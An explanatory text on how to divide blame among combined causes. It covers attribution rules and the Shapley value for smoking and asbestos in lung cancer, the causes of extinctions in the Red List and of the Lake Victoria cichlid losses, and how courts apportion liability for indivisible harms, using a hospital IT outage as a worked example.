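A doctor can't say what each combination of causes would have done to a single patient with lung cancer. Luo and colleagues work out a fair division of blame for each kind of patient this one might be, then average those divisions.

A patient's *latent causal type* is a set of four yes-or-no answers: whether the person would develop cancer with neither exposure, with asbestos alone, with smoking alone, and with both. There are 16 possible combinations. A patient who had both exposures and developed cancer must have a "yes" for the last answer, which leaves eight. If neither exposure ever protects anyone, only five remain, the same five as in the earlier table of what would have prevented each cancer.

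Next comes a rule that divides responsibility for each type. Luo and colleagues set out three in full. Each cell gives the percentages for smoking, asbestos and background causes:

| Type of patient | Active-only rule | Balanced rule | Workplace-oriented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed both exposures | 50 / 50 / 0 | 30 / 30 / 40 | 40 / 60 / 0 |
| Needed only smoking | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 80 / 20 / 0 |
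| Needed only asbestos | 0 / 100 / 0 | 10 / 50 / 40 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Either exposure was enough | 50 / 50 / 0 | 40 / 40 / 20 | 30 / 70 / 0 |
| Would have developed cancer anyway | 0 / 0 / 100 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 0 / 10 / 90 |

The active-only rule is the even-handed one, and a fourth, smoking-oriented rule is the counterpart of the workplace-oriented one.

#### When the unknown mixture doesn't matter

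The four risks leave open how the 4,510 patients divide among the types, and both of these mixtures fit them:

| Type of patient | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Needed both exposures | 3,010 | 3,560 |
| Needed only smoking | 830 | 280 |
| Needed only asbestos | 550 | 0 |
| Either exposure was enough | 0 | 550 |
| Would have developed cancer anyway | 120 | 120 |

In the first mixture, the active-only rule assigns smoking 830 whole cancers and half of 3,010, a total of 2,335. In the second, it assigns smoking 280 whole cancers, half of 3,560 and half of 550, which also comes to 2,335. The totals match because moving from the first mixture to the second without changing the four risks means taking one patient from each of the two "needed only" types for every one added to each of the other two types that depend on the exposures. Each such swap subtracts all of one cancer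 and none of the other from smoking's total, and adds half of each of the two new ones, so the total stays the same.

So a rule gives an exact answer if, for each exposure, the percentages for the two "needed only" types add up to the same total as those for "needed both" and "either was enough". Luo and colleagues call this the balance condition and prove that it is sufficient, provided there is no confounding and no protective effect. The balanced rule also meets it, since smoking's percentages give 60 + 10 = 30 + 40. The workplace-oriented rule does not, because 80 + 0 is more than 40 + 30, so the data give only a range.

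#### Four answers from one set of data

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-only | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| Balanced | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
| Workplace-oriented | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

The ranges in the last two rows are about 1.2 points wide, and Luo and colleagues note that each lies wholly on one side of 50%. They say investigators using the smoking-oriented rule can conclude that smoking bears primary responsibility. That conclusion is correct given the rule, but the range covers only the uncertainty about the mixture of patients. Smoking's share changes by about 30 points from one rule to another, so a court that saw only "61.2–62.4%" would greatly overestimate how much the medical evidence had settled.

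The balanced rule's background share of 37.4% is also a product of the rule. Only 2.7% of these patients would have developed cancer anyway. The rest of the background share comes from assigning 20% or 40% of every other cancer to background causes, including cancers that would not have happened without the exposures. Luo and colleagues defend this by saying that courts take age, illness and lifestyle into account. Some courts may, but then the percentage reflects a legal policy, and no study of lung cancer could confirm or refute it.

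Two of the rules also assign blame to exposures that made no difference. When smoking alone was enough to cause a patient's disease, the workplace-oriented rule still assigns 20% to asbestos for creating a hazardous environment. Carelessness that did not harm this patient may deserve a penalty, but a reader can't tell how much of the 57% is penalty unless the report lists it separately from the share for actual harm.

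The choice of rule matters less when every rule ranks the causes the same way. Luo and colleagues also try an invented set of risks in which asbestos alone causes cancer in 4% of people, with the other three risks unchanged. Asbestos then gets a larger share than smoking under all four rules, and smoking gets no more than 33.5% even under the smoking-oriented rule. An investigator with data like these could report that asbestos mattered more than smoking without defending any particular rule.

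#### The even-handed rule is the Shapley value

The active-only rule gives the same result as the Shapley value. Smoking adds 0.83 points to the risk if it comes first and 3.84 if it comes second. The average is 2.335, and

2.335 / 4.51 = 51.8%.

Asbestos adds 0.55 or 3.56 points, an average of 2.055, which is 45.6% of 4.51. The earlier comparison of rules gave 53% and 47% because it left out the background risk and divided only 4.39 points.

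The active-only rule and the Shapley value give the same overall answer because they agree for every type of patient. Both split the effect equally when a patient needed both exposures or when either was enough, and both assign all of it to one exposure when only that one mattered. Averaging these shares over the patients gives the same answer as applying the Shapley formula to the average risks. The active-only rule therefore has the same strengths as the Shapley value and is open to the same objection about symmetry.

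### Reporting the number

Whoever publishes a share should give readers enough to recalculate it and to disagree with it. Besides the outcome and comparison case, that takes five things:

1. The list of causes, how the investigator grouped them, and whether any of them brought about another.
2. The rule, with the reason for choosing it. If the reason is somebody's conduct, the report should say so and give the figure without that adjustment as well.
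3. The range of answers under other defensible rules. The attribution bounds give the widest range for two causes.
4. Any uncertainty from the data, such as sampling error or an unknown mixture of types, kept apart from the range in step 3.
5. The decision the number is for, and any likely use for which it is unsuitable.

For the outage, the result could read: "Of the 100 hours lost, we assign 55 to the AI failure and 45 to the weak backups. We treated everything the hospital controlled as one cause and everything the vendor controlled as another. We used the Shapley value, which gives each cause half of the 90 hours that needed both, because the parties asked for a division that ignores fault. Other defensible rules would assign the AI failure anything from 10 to 100 hours. Each loss we measured from the server logs is accurate to within an hour. These shares are for dividing the October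 bill, and they don't show who was careless or what the hospital should repair first."

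## Assigning causes to extinctions

Biologists cannot rerun an extinction to test an explanation of it, the way engineers can often rebuild a system after an outage and make it fail again. They have to work out what would have happened otherwise from old records, lake mud and places where events took a different course.

### Counting causes in the Red List

General claims about extinctions often rest on the Red List, whose assessors choose causes for each species from a standard list of threats. The 2017 edition included 935 plants and animals that had died out since 1500, had possibly died out, or survived only in captivity or cultivation. Assessors named *alien species*, which people have moved outside their natural range, as a cause of 300 of these losses (261 of the 782 animals and 39 of the 153 plants), and native species as a cause of 28.

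An assessor can name several threats to one species, which then counts once under each of them. The 300 species with an alien cause had, on average, one other kind of threat each. The percentages of those 300 species facing each kind of threat would therefore add up to about 200%. That total is correct, but it makes the percentages unsuitable for a pie chart.

Suppose ten bird species have died out on an island where people introduced rats and cleared the forest. Rats are the only recorded cause for three of the species, clearing is the only recorded cause for two, and both are recorded for the other five.

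| Counting rule | Rats | Clearing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Only cause | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Main cause, if assessors choose clearing for four of the five shared cases | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Equal split of each shared case | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

"Rats contributed to 80% of the extinctions" and "clearing was the main cause of 60%" could both be accurate summaries of these ten bird extinctions. Anyone can count from the records how many extinctions a factor contributed to and how many it caused alone. When an extinction had several causes, naming the main one requires a judgement about that case, and dividing the blame requires a rule, such as equal shares.

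The Red List figure of 300 includes every species for which alien species were listed as a cause of extinction, whether or not other causes were also listed. Alien species were the only listed cause for 126 of them, so the number for which they were the main cause could be from 126 to 300.

No species had a native plant or animal as its only listed cause of extinction. The listed causes for Steller's sea cow, a marine mammal that fed on kelp, include a native sea urchin. Hunters killed the sea otters that ate the urchins, so the urchins multiplied and destroyed most of the kelp. A list that includes both hunting and urchins is correct, but it omits that hunting led to the increase in urchins.

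A more detailed database could score each threat by how much of the population it reached and how fast numbers fell there. Such scores would distinguish a threat that affected one valley from one that affected the whole island, but they would not show how to divide the blame for an effect that two threats produced together. The hypothetical mammal that lived on stripped land until cats arrived would get a low score for lost cover and a high one for cats, although neither alone would have caused its extinction.

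The ranking of threats also depends on how the Red List groups them. Among the extinct plants, alien species are listed as a threat to 39 species, harvesting to 36 and agriculture to 30. If the Red List treated harvesting and agriculture as one threat, it would overtake alien species unless at least 27 plants were listed under both.

Species that are counted separately may not have died out in separate events. Biologists think that the rosy wolfsnail, a predator, wiped out at least 134 other snail species after people released it on South Pacific islands to control a pest. If all 134 are in the 2017 figures, the wolfsnail accounts for more than half of the 261 animal species.

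The missing entries affect the estimate most. Assessors listed no cause for 461 of the 935 species. Alien species contributed to 32% of the extinctions if we count those 461 as having no alien cause, and to 63% if we leave them out. Leaving them out assumes that the undocumented extinctions had the same mixture of causes as the documented ones. That may be wrong, because naturalists are more likely to notice a snake eating an island's birds than a slow change in its soil. Even if every existing list of causes is correct and complete, the true figure could be anywhere from 32% to 81%, depending on how many of the 461 extinctions involved alien species.

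### More invaders or more harmful invaders

When assessors list both an alien species and habitat change as causes of an extinction, readers can't tell how the two combined. The alien species may have been a *driver*, which caused the decline, or a *passenger*, which only spread through habitat where damage was already killing the native species.

If habitat change and an invasive species both contributed to a decline, they may have interacted. *Interactive effects of habitat modification and species invasion on native species decline* (Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In a *numerically mediated* interaction, the habitat change increases the number of invaders, as when pigs in Hawaii help mosquitoes to spread. In a *functionally moderated* interaction, the habitat change increases the harm that each invader does. Cats in Australia, for example,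 hunted more successfully in the open. Similarly, an introduced gecko in Hawaii reduced the numbers of a native gecko by competing with it for insects, but only where human disturbance had made the insects gather in clumps.

The two kinds of interaction can produce identical losses. Suppose an island bird can replace 200 deaths a year. Stripping the land of cover doesn't kill any birds by itself, but it makes cats either more numerous or more deadly:

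| | More cats | Deadlier cats |
|---|---|---|
| Cats on intact land | 20 | 20 |
| Birds each cat kills there in a year | 5 | 5 |
| Total killed on intact land | 100 | 100 |
| Cats on stripped land | 100 | 20 |
| Birds each cat kills there in a year | 5 | 25 |
| Total killed on stripped land | 500 | 500 |

In both versions, the bird can survive either cats or stripped land alone, but it dies out where it faces both. Removing every cat would have saved 500 birds a year and restoring the cover would have saved 400, so either would have prevented the extinction. Any rule that divides the blame using only these totals would give the same shares in both versions.

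The difference matters when conservationists can remove only some of the cats. Suppose trappers can reduce them to 10. If the problem was more cats, the remaining 10 kill 50 birds a year and the species survives. If the problem was deadlier cats, they kill 250 and the species still dies out. To save it, the trappers would have to reduce the cats to eight and keep them there.

How quickly restoring the cover helps also depends on whether the cats have become deadlier or more numerous. Deadlier cats become less deadly as soon as the plants grow back. But if cats have multiplied, all 100 are still there when the cover returns, and they go on killing 500 birds a year until their numbers fall. A population of 1,000 birds would shrink by 300 a year and be gone in less than four years, so the island would need trapping as well. The effect of trapping alone might not last, because stripped land can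 support 100 cats again once the trappers leave.

### The cichlids of Lake Victoria

Lake Victoria, in East Africa, once had more than 500 species of haplochromine cichlids, most of them small fish that lived nowhere else. About 200 had disappeared by the end of the 1980s. *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria* (Ngoepe, Merz and colleagues, 2024) calls this the largest mass extinction scientists have witnessed.

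The three main candidate causes are the Nile perch, nutrient pollution and fishing. The perch is a large predator that people introduced. Nutrient pollution, or *eutrophication*, feeds algae, makes the water murkier and leaves the bottom of the lake short of oxygen.

The size of the loss in Lake Victoria is easy to misread because the percentage depends on how many species are thought to have lived there. Bulleri, Bruno and Benedetti-Cecchi write in *Beyond Competition* (2008) that the Nile perch caused the extinction of two-thirds of the lake's endemic fish (those found nowhere else). Ngoepe and colleagues put the loss at about 40% of the endemic cichlids. Both figures may refer to about the same number of missing species. An early estimate, extrapolated from one gulf to the whole lake, was that about 200 of some 300 haplochromine cichlid species, or two-thirds, had disappeared or were in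 danger. Biologists now think there were more than 500 species, and 200 is 40% of 500.

Whether we count fish or species matters when assigning causes, because the number of fish can fall for decades before any species dies out, and it can recover without a lost species returning.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1907 | Fishers begin using gillnets |
| About 1920 | Fishers begin using beach seines, and nutrient pollution becomes detectable |
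| About 1939 | Tilapias, which are larger cichlids, begin to decline inshore in Mwanza Gulf, Tanzania |
| 1954 | Somebody secretly puts Nile perch into the lake in Uganda |
| About 1954 | Haplochromines begin to decline inshore in Mwanza Gulf |
| 1961 | First report of Nile perch in Mwanza Gulf |
| 1962–63 | Officials in Uganda and Kenya release more perch |
| 1970s | Fishers deplete the haplochromines of Nyanza Gulf, Kenya |
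| 1982–87 | Perch replace most native fish in catches, first in Uganda and then in Tanzania |
| 1986 | Fishers give up the haplochromine fishery in Mwanza Gulf |
| 1987 | The last haplochromines disappear from most of Mwanza Gulf |

The date of the first release comes partly from a participant's confession. Pringle (2005) recounts that Ugandan fishermen caught eight Nile perch in 1960, and scientists accused the country's fisheries department of introducing them illegally. In 1978 John Ofulla Amaras, a former fish guard, wrote to a newspaper that he and several others had brought perch from Lake Albert in August 1954 on a senior official's orders.

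### The order of events

A cause has to come before its effect, so dates can rule a candidate out. Trawl surveys of Lake Victoria began only in 1969, after the lake had already changed. Ngoepe and colleagues looked further back using fish teeth preserved in the mud. They took two cores from Mwanza Gulf, cut each into one-centimetre layers covering about 200 years, and sorted 635 teeth into broad groups of fish.

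Haplochromine teeth in the inshore core became more common until about 1954 (±3 years), then less common. Perch did not become abundant in the gulf until 1982–83, so their boom can't have started that decline. The gap between the decline and the perch's first arrival is only about seven years, but a few early perch could hardly have reduced the cichlids of a whole gulf.

Ngoepe and colleagues suggest that pollution started the decline of the smaller haplochromines. They doubt that fishing did, because small haplochromines could swim through the 127 mm mesh of the new nets. Fishing may have started the decline of tilapias and the largest haplochromines, and the perch may then have accelerated the collapse.

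King, Wienhues and colleagues (2024), in *Anthropogenic Eutrophication Drives Major Food Web Changes in Mwanza Gulf, Lake Victoria*, dated the pollution by measuring traces of algal pigment in cores from the same gulf. The pigments stayed low until the 1920s, rose rapidly until about 1985 and then levelled off. Most of the increase came before the perch boom, which counts against the idea that the perch made the lake green by eating the fish that grazed on algae. King and colleagues attribute the increase to nutrients.

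The evidence that pollution was the initial cause is still weaker than the evidence that the perch was not. Pollution came first, but inshore haplochromines kept increasing for more than 30 years after it began. Perhaps it did little harm until oxygen or visibility fell below some threshold, but the teeth are not enough evidence to confirm that.

The offshore core is harder to explain, because its haplochromines had been declining since the early 1800s, before there were gillnets, detectable pollution or perch. Either something else was reducing them or the dates are wrong. Ngoepe and colleagues dated the core partly by using another from the same spot. King and colleagues, who dated that other core, report large uncertainties for anything before about 1900.

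The teeth are also a limited record of extinction. Each layer held only about 11 on average, and they show which group a fish belonged to but not which species. Ngoepe and colleagues also couldn't confidently identify any tooth as a Nile perch's, although perch later dominated the catches. Their results are therefore evidence about when cichlids became scarcer, but they don't show how many species would have survived the scarcity if the perch had never come.

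The timing of the haplochromines' final disappearance suggests that the perch caused it. *Causes and effects of the Lake Victoria ecological revolution* notes that they disappeared in 1987, after the perch boom and after the haplochromine fishery had ended in 1986. Fishing cannot have removed the last of them, though it might have left too few to withstand a predator.

### Places with one cause but not the other

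An experimenter would want four versions of the lake: one with neither perch nor pollution, one with only perch, one with only pollution, and one with both. Including fishing as a third cause would double the number to eight. Other lakes can sometimes stand in for the missing versions. People also introduced Nile perch to lakes Kyoga and Nabugabo, and *Tropical fish in a warming world* reports that native fish populations collapsed there too.

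That is good evidence that the perch matters, but its strength depends on what else was happening in those lakes. If they were much cleaner than Lake Victoria, the collapse of their cichlids would suggest that perch can do the damage without pollution. A polluted lake that never received perch would be just as useful, because it would show how many cichlids pollution can remove by itself.

Within Lake Victoria, researchers went on catching haplochromine cichlids near the shore, where perch were less common, after these fish had become rare in open water. How fast a species declined also seemed to depend partly on how much of its habitat it shared with the perch. King and colleagues note that pollution has been worst in shallow inshore gulfs, so cleaner water doesn't obviously explain why more cichlids survived near the shore. But many species disappeared there as well, so either a few perch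 were enough to wipe them out or something else was harming them.

### Partial recoveries

If a population recovers after one cause weakens while the others persist, that cause was probably holding it down. Heavy fishing eventually reduced the Nile perch, and *Biodiversity and Fishery Sustainability in the Lake Victoria Basin* reports that some native species then reappeared, including a few that people had thought extinct. The algal pigments in the Mwanza cores had stopped rising by then but had not fallen back to their earlier level, so the fish seem to have recovered without a return to clean water.

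This is the closest thing to an experiment on the perch, but it tests only the species that were still alive, which may be the ones that cope best with murky water. King and colleagues say that the total weight of haplochromines has partly recovered while much of their diversity remains lost, so the recovery is weak evidence about what killed the missing species.

When native species do not recover after an invader is removed, the result is harder to interpret. In oak meadows in western North America, ecologists removed two dominant exotic grasses from experimental plots for three years, and the native plants did not regain their dominance. The grasses were probably mostly passengers, benefiting from other changes that had harmed the native plants. Elsewhere, however, an invader that caused the original damage may have changed the habitat so much that removing it no longer helps.

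### What set off the perch boom?

Nile perch were in Lake Victoria for almost 30 years before they took over, and accounts of the haplochromine extinctions differ most in how they explain this delay. In *The Nile perch invasion in Lake Victoria*, van Zwieten, Kolding and colleagues (2015) ask whether the invasion caused the haplochromines' decline or resulted from it.

Fishing could have made the increase in perch a consequence of haplochromine decline as well as a cause. Haplochromines ate young perch and competed with them for food. According to *Causes and effects of the Lake Victoria ecological revolution*, fishers in Nyanza Gulf removed so many haplochromines that young perch began to survive there in large numbers. Older perch then spread in waves to other parts of the lake and sharply reduced the haplochromines there. In Didham and colleagues' terms, fishing increased the number of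 invaders.

If this account is right, fishing and the perch are successive steps in one causal chain. Lighter fishing in Nyanza Gulf might then have prevented, or at least delayed, losses in Tanzanian waters hundreds of kilometres away. Adding the losses due to fishing to those due to the perch would count the Tanzanian losses twice.

Some biologists conclude that haplochromines declined only after the perch had begun to expand. *Was Lates Late?* proposes a null model, in which nothing special set off the perch boom, since steady growth can look like a long delay followed by an explosion. The official releases at Entebbe in 1962 and 1963 put 374 perch into the lake. If their number had grown by 60% every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would have been about 41,000 after ten years, or fewer than one for every square kilometre of water, and 4.5 million after twenty.

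The first reports blamed mainly the perch, but research published since 2020 puts more weight on pollution. *Effects of food quantity and quality on the life history of Daphnia*, a 2025 paper on the lake's water fleas, gives a sequence of events that most sides could accept. Human effects on the lake were noticeable from the 1920s, but the most dramatic changes came in the early 1980s, when the perch expanded and the haplochromines collapsed.

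The best-supported cause depends on the outcome being explained. The perch boom fails the but-for test for the falling numbers in Mwanza Gulf from the 1950s, for which pollution is a plausible but unproven cause. It probably passes the test for the loss of so many species by the end of the 1980s, because the final losses followed the boom, similar losses followed the perch's arrival in other lakes, and some of the surviving species recovered when the perch became scarcer. Nobody knows whether the perch would have done as much damage in a clean, lightly fished lake, so there is no sound basis for giving each cause a percentage of the blame.

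### Choosing what to do for the survivors

Ngoepe and colleagues conclude that conservation in the lake should focus on reducing nutrient pollution and promoting sustainable fishing. *Biodiversity and Fishery Sustainability in the Lake Victoria Basin* suggests that heavy fishing of Nile perch may help native species. Both could be good advice, but neither follows from a finding about what started the decline in the 1950s.

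The cause that reduced a population may not be the one that now keeps it small. Hunting or pollution can leave only a few hundred animals and then stop. The survivors may then be most at risk from a predator that would not have threatened a larger population, and another ban on hunting would not help them.

Causes also differ in how easily people can change them. The nutrients in Lake Victoria come from a century of farming, deforestation and growing towns, and reducing them would take many years. Fishers already catch Nile perch, the main species in Africa's largest inland fishery. Removing all the perch would deprive many people of their livelihoods, but catching more of them might not.

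A government should compare what each measure would save with what it would cost. Heavier perch fishing could be the best use of a small budget even if the perch played no part in the original decline.

Repairing past damage can even help an invader. Bulleri and colleagues give the example of native eelgrass, which supports many other native species but also traps drifting pieces of an invasive seaweed and helps it establish itself. Even if conservationists have correctly identified why a meadow declined, they still need to check what else will grow there when they replant it.

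## How courts divide liability for a combined harm

A biologist can leave open how much each cause contributed to an extinction, but a court has to decide whether a defendant pays and exactly how much. Courts do this by asking several questions in sequence, and they consider each party's share of the liability last.

Suppose the hospital in the outage example paid a contractor to maintain its backups, and every lost hour cost it $1,000. The vendor released an update without testing it, and the contractor let the backups become weak. The hospital sues both for its $100,000. Once it has shown that both were careless, an English, Canadian or American court would usually take four steps:

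1. *Factual cause*: did each defendant's carelessness make a difference to the loss?
2. *Scope of liability*: is this the kind of loss for which that defendant should answer?
3. *Divisibility*: can evidence separate the loss into parts with different causes?
4. *Allocation*: how should the parties share whatever nobody can separate?

Courts require proof of factual cause on the *balance of probabilities*, meaning more likely than not. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips describes how harsh this can be. A boy of 13 injured his hip falling out of a tree, and a hospital took five days to diagnose the injury. Prompt treatment would have had a 25% chance of preventing a permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him damages for the lost chance, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, awarded him nothing for it, because the disability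 had probably been inevitable since the fall. If the chance had been 51%, he would have received full damages.

American lawyers call the second step *proximate cause*, although it has little to do with causation. In a footnote, Strassfeld describes factual causation as the question "who dunnit?" and proximate cause as the question "who cares?" Suppose a nurse drives across town to fetch paper records during the outage, and a falling tree hits her car. She would not have been there without the vendor's carelessness, but a court would probably not make the vendor pay for her injuries, because untested software doesn't make trees more likely to fall. A long outage at a hospital with weak backups is different, because lost service is what makes an untested update dangerous.

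### Harms that a court can divide

Lord Phillips uses occupational diseases to explain divisibility. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, gets worse the more asbestos a person inhales. A court can therefore make each employer pay for the part of the disease that its asbestos caused, even if the division is rough. Mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes, does not get worse with further exposure once it has begun. It is an *indivisible harm*, one that evidence cannot separate into parts caused by different parties.

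A harm can be indivisible for two different reasons. Two causes may both have been necessary, as the AI failure and the weak backups were for the last 90 hours of the outage. Better science would not divide those hours between the two causes. Or one party may have caused all of the harm, but no one can tell which, as can happen when a man with mesothelioma has worked for three careless employers. In that case, better science might one day identify the employer responsible.

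The outage is partly divisible, because the contractor did not cause the first 10 hours. Under the two-stage method of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the vendor alone owes the $10,000 for those hours. If the jury considers the contractor twice as responsible as the vendor for the remaining $90,000, the contractor owes $60,000 and the vendor owes another $30,000, for a total of $40,000.

Lung cancer is indivisible too. Lord Phillips says that when two agents acted together to cause it, a defendant who wrongfully supplied one of them is liable in full. An employer who carelessly exposed a smoker to asbestos could therefore owe the whole award, less any deduction for the employee's own fault in smoking. Luo and colleagues' four rules assigned asbestos between 30% and 57% of the responsibility for such a cancer, but an English court would not reduce the employer's liability to any of those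 shares merely because smoking was also a cause.

### When one defendant cannot pay

*Joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one responsible party. A defendant who pays more than its share can then claim *contribution* from the others. Under *several-only liability*, the victim can collect from each defendant only that defendant's share. If everybody can pay, the hospital recovers $100,000 under both rules, but the results differ greatly when somebody is insolvent:

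| Rule | Both can pay | Contractor insolvent | Vendor insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $100,000 | $100,000, all from the vendor | $90,000, all from the contractor |
| Several only | $100,000 | $40,000, from the vendor | $60,000, from the contractor |

The contractor never owes more than $90,000, because joint and several liability covers only harm that a defendant helped to cause. The shares are the same throughout the table, but the rule determines whether the hospital or the solvent defendant bears the risk that the other defendant cannot pay.

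Supporters of joint and several liability usually argue that the hospital did nothing wrong and that the vendor's carelessness was necessary for every dollar of the loss. Opponents reply that the rule encourages people to sue whoever is richest, and that a company with 5% of the blame may have to pay everyone else's share. Strassfeld names the rule as one of the main targets of the American movement to limit lawsuits, and many states have since restricted it. Some keep it only for defendants whose share of the blame exceeds a threshold such as 50%.

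The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law for American states, offers a compromise. A court divides an insolvent party's share among the remaining parties, including the victim if the victim was at fault. Suppose the shares of the $90,000 are 30% for the vendor, 60% for the contractor and 10% for the hospital, and the contractor cannot pay its $54,000. The vendor is three times as responsible as the hospital, so it takes on $40,500 of the unpaid $54,000 and the hospital absorbs $13,500. The hospital then recovers $67,500 of the $90,000.

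### Weaknesses that were already there

A fragility is often nobody's fault or the victim's own fault. The four losses in the outage example are the same in every version, but what the vendor owes depends on why the backups were weak.

#### Nobody's fault

Under the thin-skull rule, a wrongdoer pays for the full injury even if a stronger person would have suffered much less. In *Athey v Leonati* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada applied similar reasoning to a man with a long history of back trouble. Two car accidents injured his back, and he later herniated a disc while warming up at a gym. The trial judge attributed 25% of the herniation to the accidents and the rest to his medical history, and awarded him a quarter of his damages. The Supreme Court awarded him full damages because the accidents were a cause of the herniation, and it saw no basis for reducing the award because blameless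 causes had also contributed.

The House of Lords extended the thin-skull rule to poverty in *Lagden v O'Connor* (2003). A man whose car had been hit by a careless driver could not afford to hire a replacement, so he used a more expensive service that gave him credit. A richer man would have paid less, but the defendant had to cover the extra cost. Courts developed the rule for bodily injuries, however, and apply it less consistently to property and business losses. A hospital and its vendor would also probably have a contract that limited what either could claim.

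#### A weakness that would have got worse anyway

The Canadian court distinguished a thin skull from a *crumbling skull*, a condition that would have harmed the victim even without the defendant. A defendant has to restore the victim's original position but not improve on it. If there was a measurable risk that the condition would have caused the same harm later, a court reduces the damages to reflect that risk. The Canadian court did not reduce Athey's damages because the trial judge had not found a measurable risk that his disc would have herniated without the accidents.

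Suppose a man of 45 earns $50,000 a year and expects to work until he is 65. A careless driver injures his weak back, and he never works again. If his back would otherwise have let him work until 65, he has lost $1,000,000, ignoring interest and inflation. If there was a 30% chance that it would have forced him to retire at 55 anyway, the court deducts 30% of the last ten years' earnings, or $150,000, and awards $850,000.

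His back condition was a cause of the injury in both versions. The deduction depends on what the condition would have done in the comparison case. Like anyone who points to a replacement cause, a defendant therefore needs evidence of how the condition would have developed, as well as proof that it existed.

#### The victim's fault

For a long time, victims in common-law countries recovered nothing if their own carelessness had contributed to the harm. Under *comparative fault*, which replaced that rule, courts reduce the victim's damages instead. Strassfeld counts 44 American states that had adopted some form of it by the mid-1980s. In an English asbestos case, *Barker v Corus* (2006), the lower courts deducted 20% because the victim had failed to protect himself while self-employed.

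If the hospital itself neglected the backups and was two thirds responsible for the last 90 hours, it would recover $10,000 for the first ten hours and $30,000 for the rest. But many American states bar recovery by a victim who was more than half responsible. In those states, the hospital would recover only the $10,000, or perhaps nothing if the court treated the outage as one loss.

#### A third party's fault

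If an outside contractor neglected the backups, the hospital can sue the contractor as well as the vendor, and how much it recovers depends on the rule for defendants who cannot pay. The contractor's fault does not by itself excuse the vendor.

| Why the backups were weak | Rule | What the hospital can collect from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A flood ruined them the night before | Thin skull | $100,000 |
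| Decaying wiring ruined them, and had a 30% chance of stopping the service for the same 100 hours anyway | Crumbling skull | $70,000 |
| The hospital neglected them | Comparative fault | $40,000, or less in states with a cut-off |
| A contractor neglected them | Joint and several, or several only | Up to $100,000, or $40,000 |

A vendor that wants to pay less therefore has to prove that the backups were weak and that either somebody should have fixed them or they would have caused the loss by themselves.

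### An 18% increase in risk

In Sienkiewicz, the other cause was nobody's fault and the defendant probably made no difference. Enid Costello worked at a steel drum factory in Cheshire from 1966 to 1984. She spent most of her time in an office but walked through areas with asbestos dust, for which her employer's successor, Greif, was legally responsible. She died of mesothelioma in 2006, aged 74. Like everyone else, she had also breathed small amounts of asbestos in ordinary air.

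The trial judge found that ordinary air gave her a risk of 24 in a million, and that the factory raised it to 28.39 in a million, an increase of 18%. On those figures, and with the assumptions described earlier, the probability of necessity for the factory's dust was

(28.39 − 24) / 28.39 = 15%.

Greif argued that Costello's daughter, who brought the claim, had to show that the factory had more than doubled the risk, which would have put the probability that it caused the harm above 50%. The factory had increased the risk by only 18%, so the trial judge dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and in 2011 the UK Supreme Court upheld the reversal, which left Greif liable for all of the damage.

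#### Where the special rule came from

In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords considered the cases of workers with mesothelioma whom several employers had wrongly exposed to asbestos. None of the claimants could show which employer's dust had caused the disease, so under the ordinary rule every employer would have escaped liability. The judges decided that an employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk.

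Four years later, in *Barker*, the House of Lords limited what each employer owed. Lord Hoffmann treated the damage as the risk of disease instead of the disease itself. This let the judges apportion liability, because a risk, unlike a disease, can be divided. Each defendant would pay in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this part of the decision within months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, anyone liable for a victim's mesothelioma is liable for all of it, jointly and severally with any other responsible party.

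Given the trial judge's risk figures, Greif would therefore have owed nothing under the doubling test, about 15% of the damages under *Barker*, and 100% under the Act, even though the medical evidence was the same under all three.

#### Why the doubling argument failed

The judges held that the *Fairchild* rule applied even though the only other source of asbestos was ordinary air. *Barker* had already settled that the competing exposure could be innocent. Under the *Fairchild* rule, a claimant needs to prove only a material increase in risk, and "material" means more than trivial. Requiring the risk to double would have restored the test that the rule had replaced.

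Lord Phillips also doubted the statistics. Most of the data came from people heavily exposed at work, and nobody knew whether they could be extrapolated to someone like Costello. Scientists had also abandoned the theory that a single fibre causes each case, under which the chance that a given source was to blame would equal its share of the fibres. If early and late exposures combine to cause the cancer, a small dose may have been necessary even though most of the fibres came from elsewhere.

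Lord Rodger objected more generally that statistics describe groups, whereas Costello's cancer either would or would not have developed without the factory's dust. Lady Hale compared the problem to being run over by an unidentified taxi in a town where most taxis are blue. The fact that most are blue doesn't prove that a blue one hit you. But she also asked why a judge's hunches about human behaviour should count for more than well-researched statistics. Her question is fair, because judges always rely on general patterns to decide what probably happened in a case.

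The doubling test has another defect that better data would not fix. Lord Phillips imagines four employers who each supplied a quarter of a victim's asbestos. Each has only a 25% chance of having caused the disease, so all four would escape liability under the ordinary rule, even though at least one of them certainly caused it through wrongdoing. This is a strong argument for the special rule in *Fairchild*, but a much weaker one in Costello's case, where the most likely cause was asbestos in the general atmosphere. Lady Hale accepted that the law now made a defendant fully responsible for a disease that it probably did not cause, and Lord Brown called the route to that result "quixotic".

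The rule is also narrow. In *Wilsher* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight, and only one of the five possible causes, excess oxygen, was the hospital's fault. The House of Lords refused to treat the increase in risk as proof of causation. Lord Hoffmann later explained that the rule applies only if the competing causes work in the same way, so it would not help someone whose lung cancer came from either asbestos or smoking when nobody could tell which.

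### Does causation come in degrees?

Juries in many countries assign percentages to the parties, and lawyers disagree about whether those percentages can measure causation. Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test, says they cannot, because if each of two people's carelessness was necessary for a death, each person caused the death, not a fraction of it. In his 1988 defence of joint and several liability, he argues that percentages only compare the parties' responsibility. On this view, a vendor with a one-third share is still fully responsible for the $90,000.

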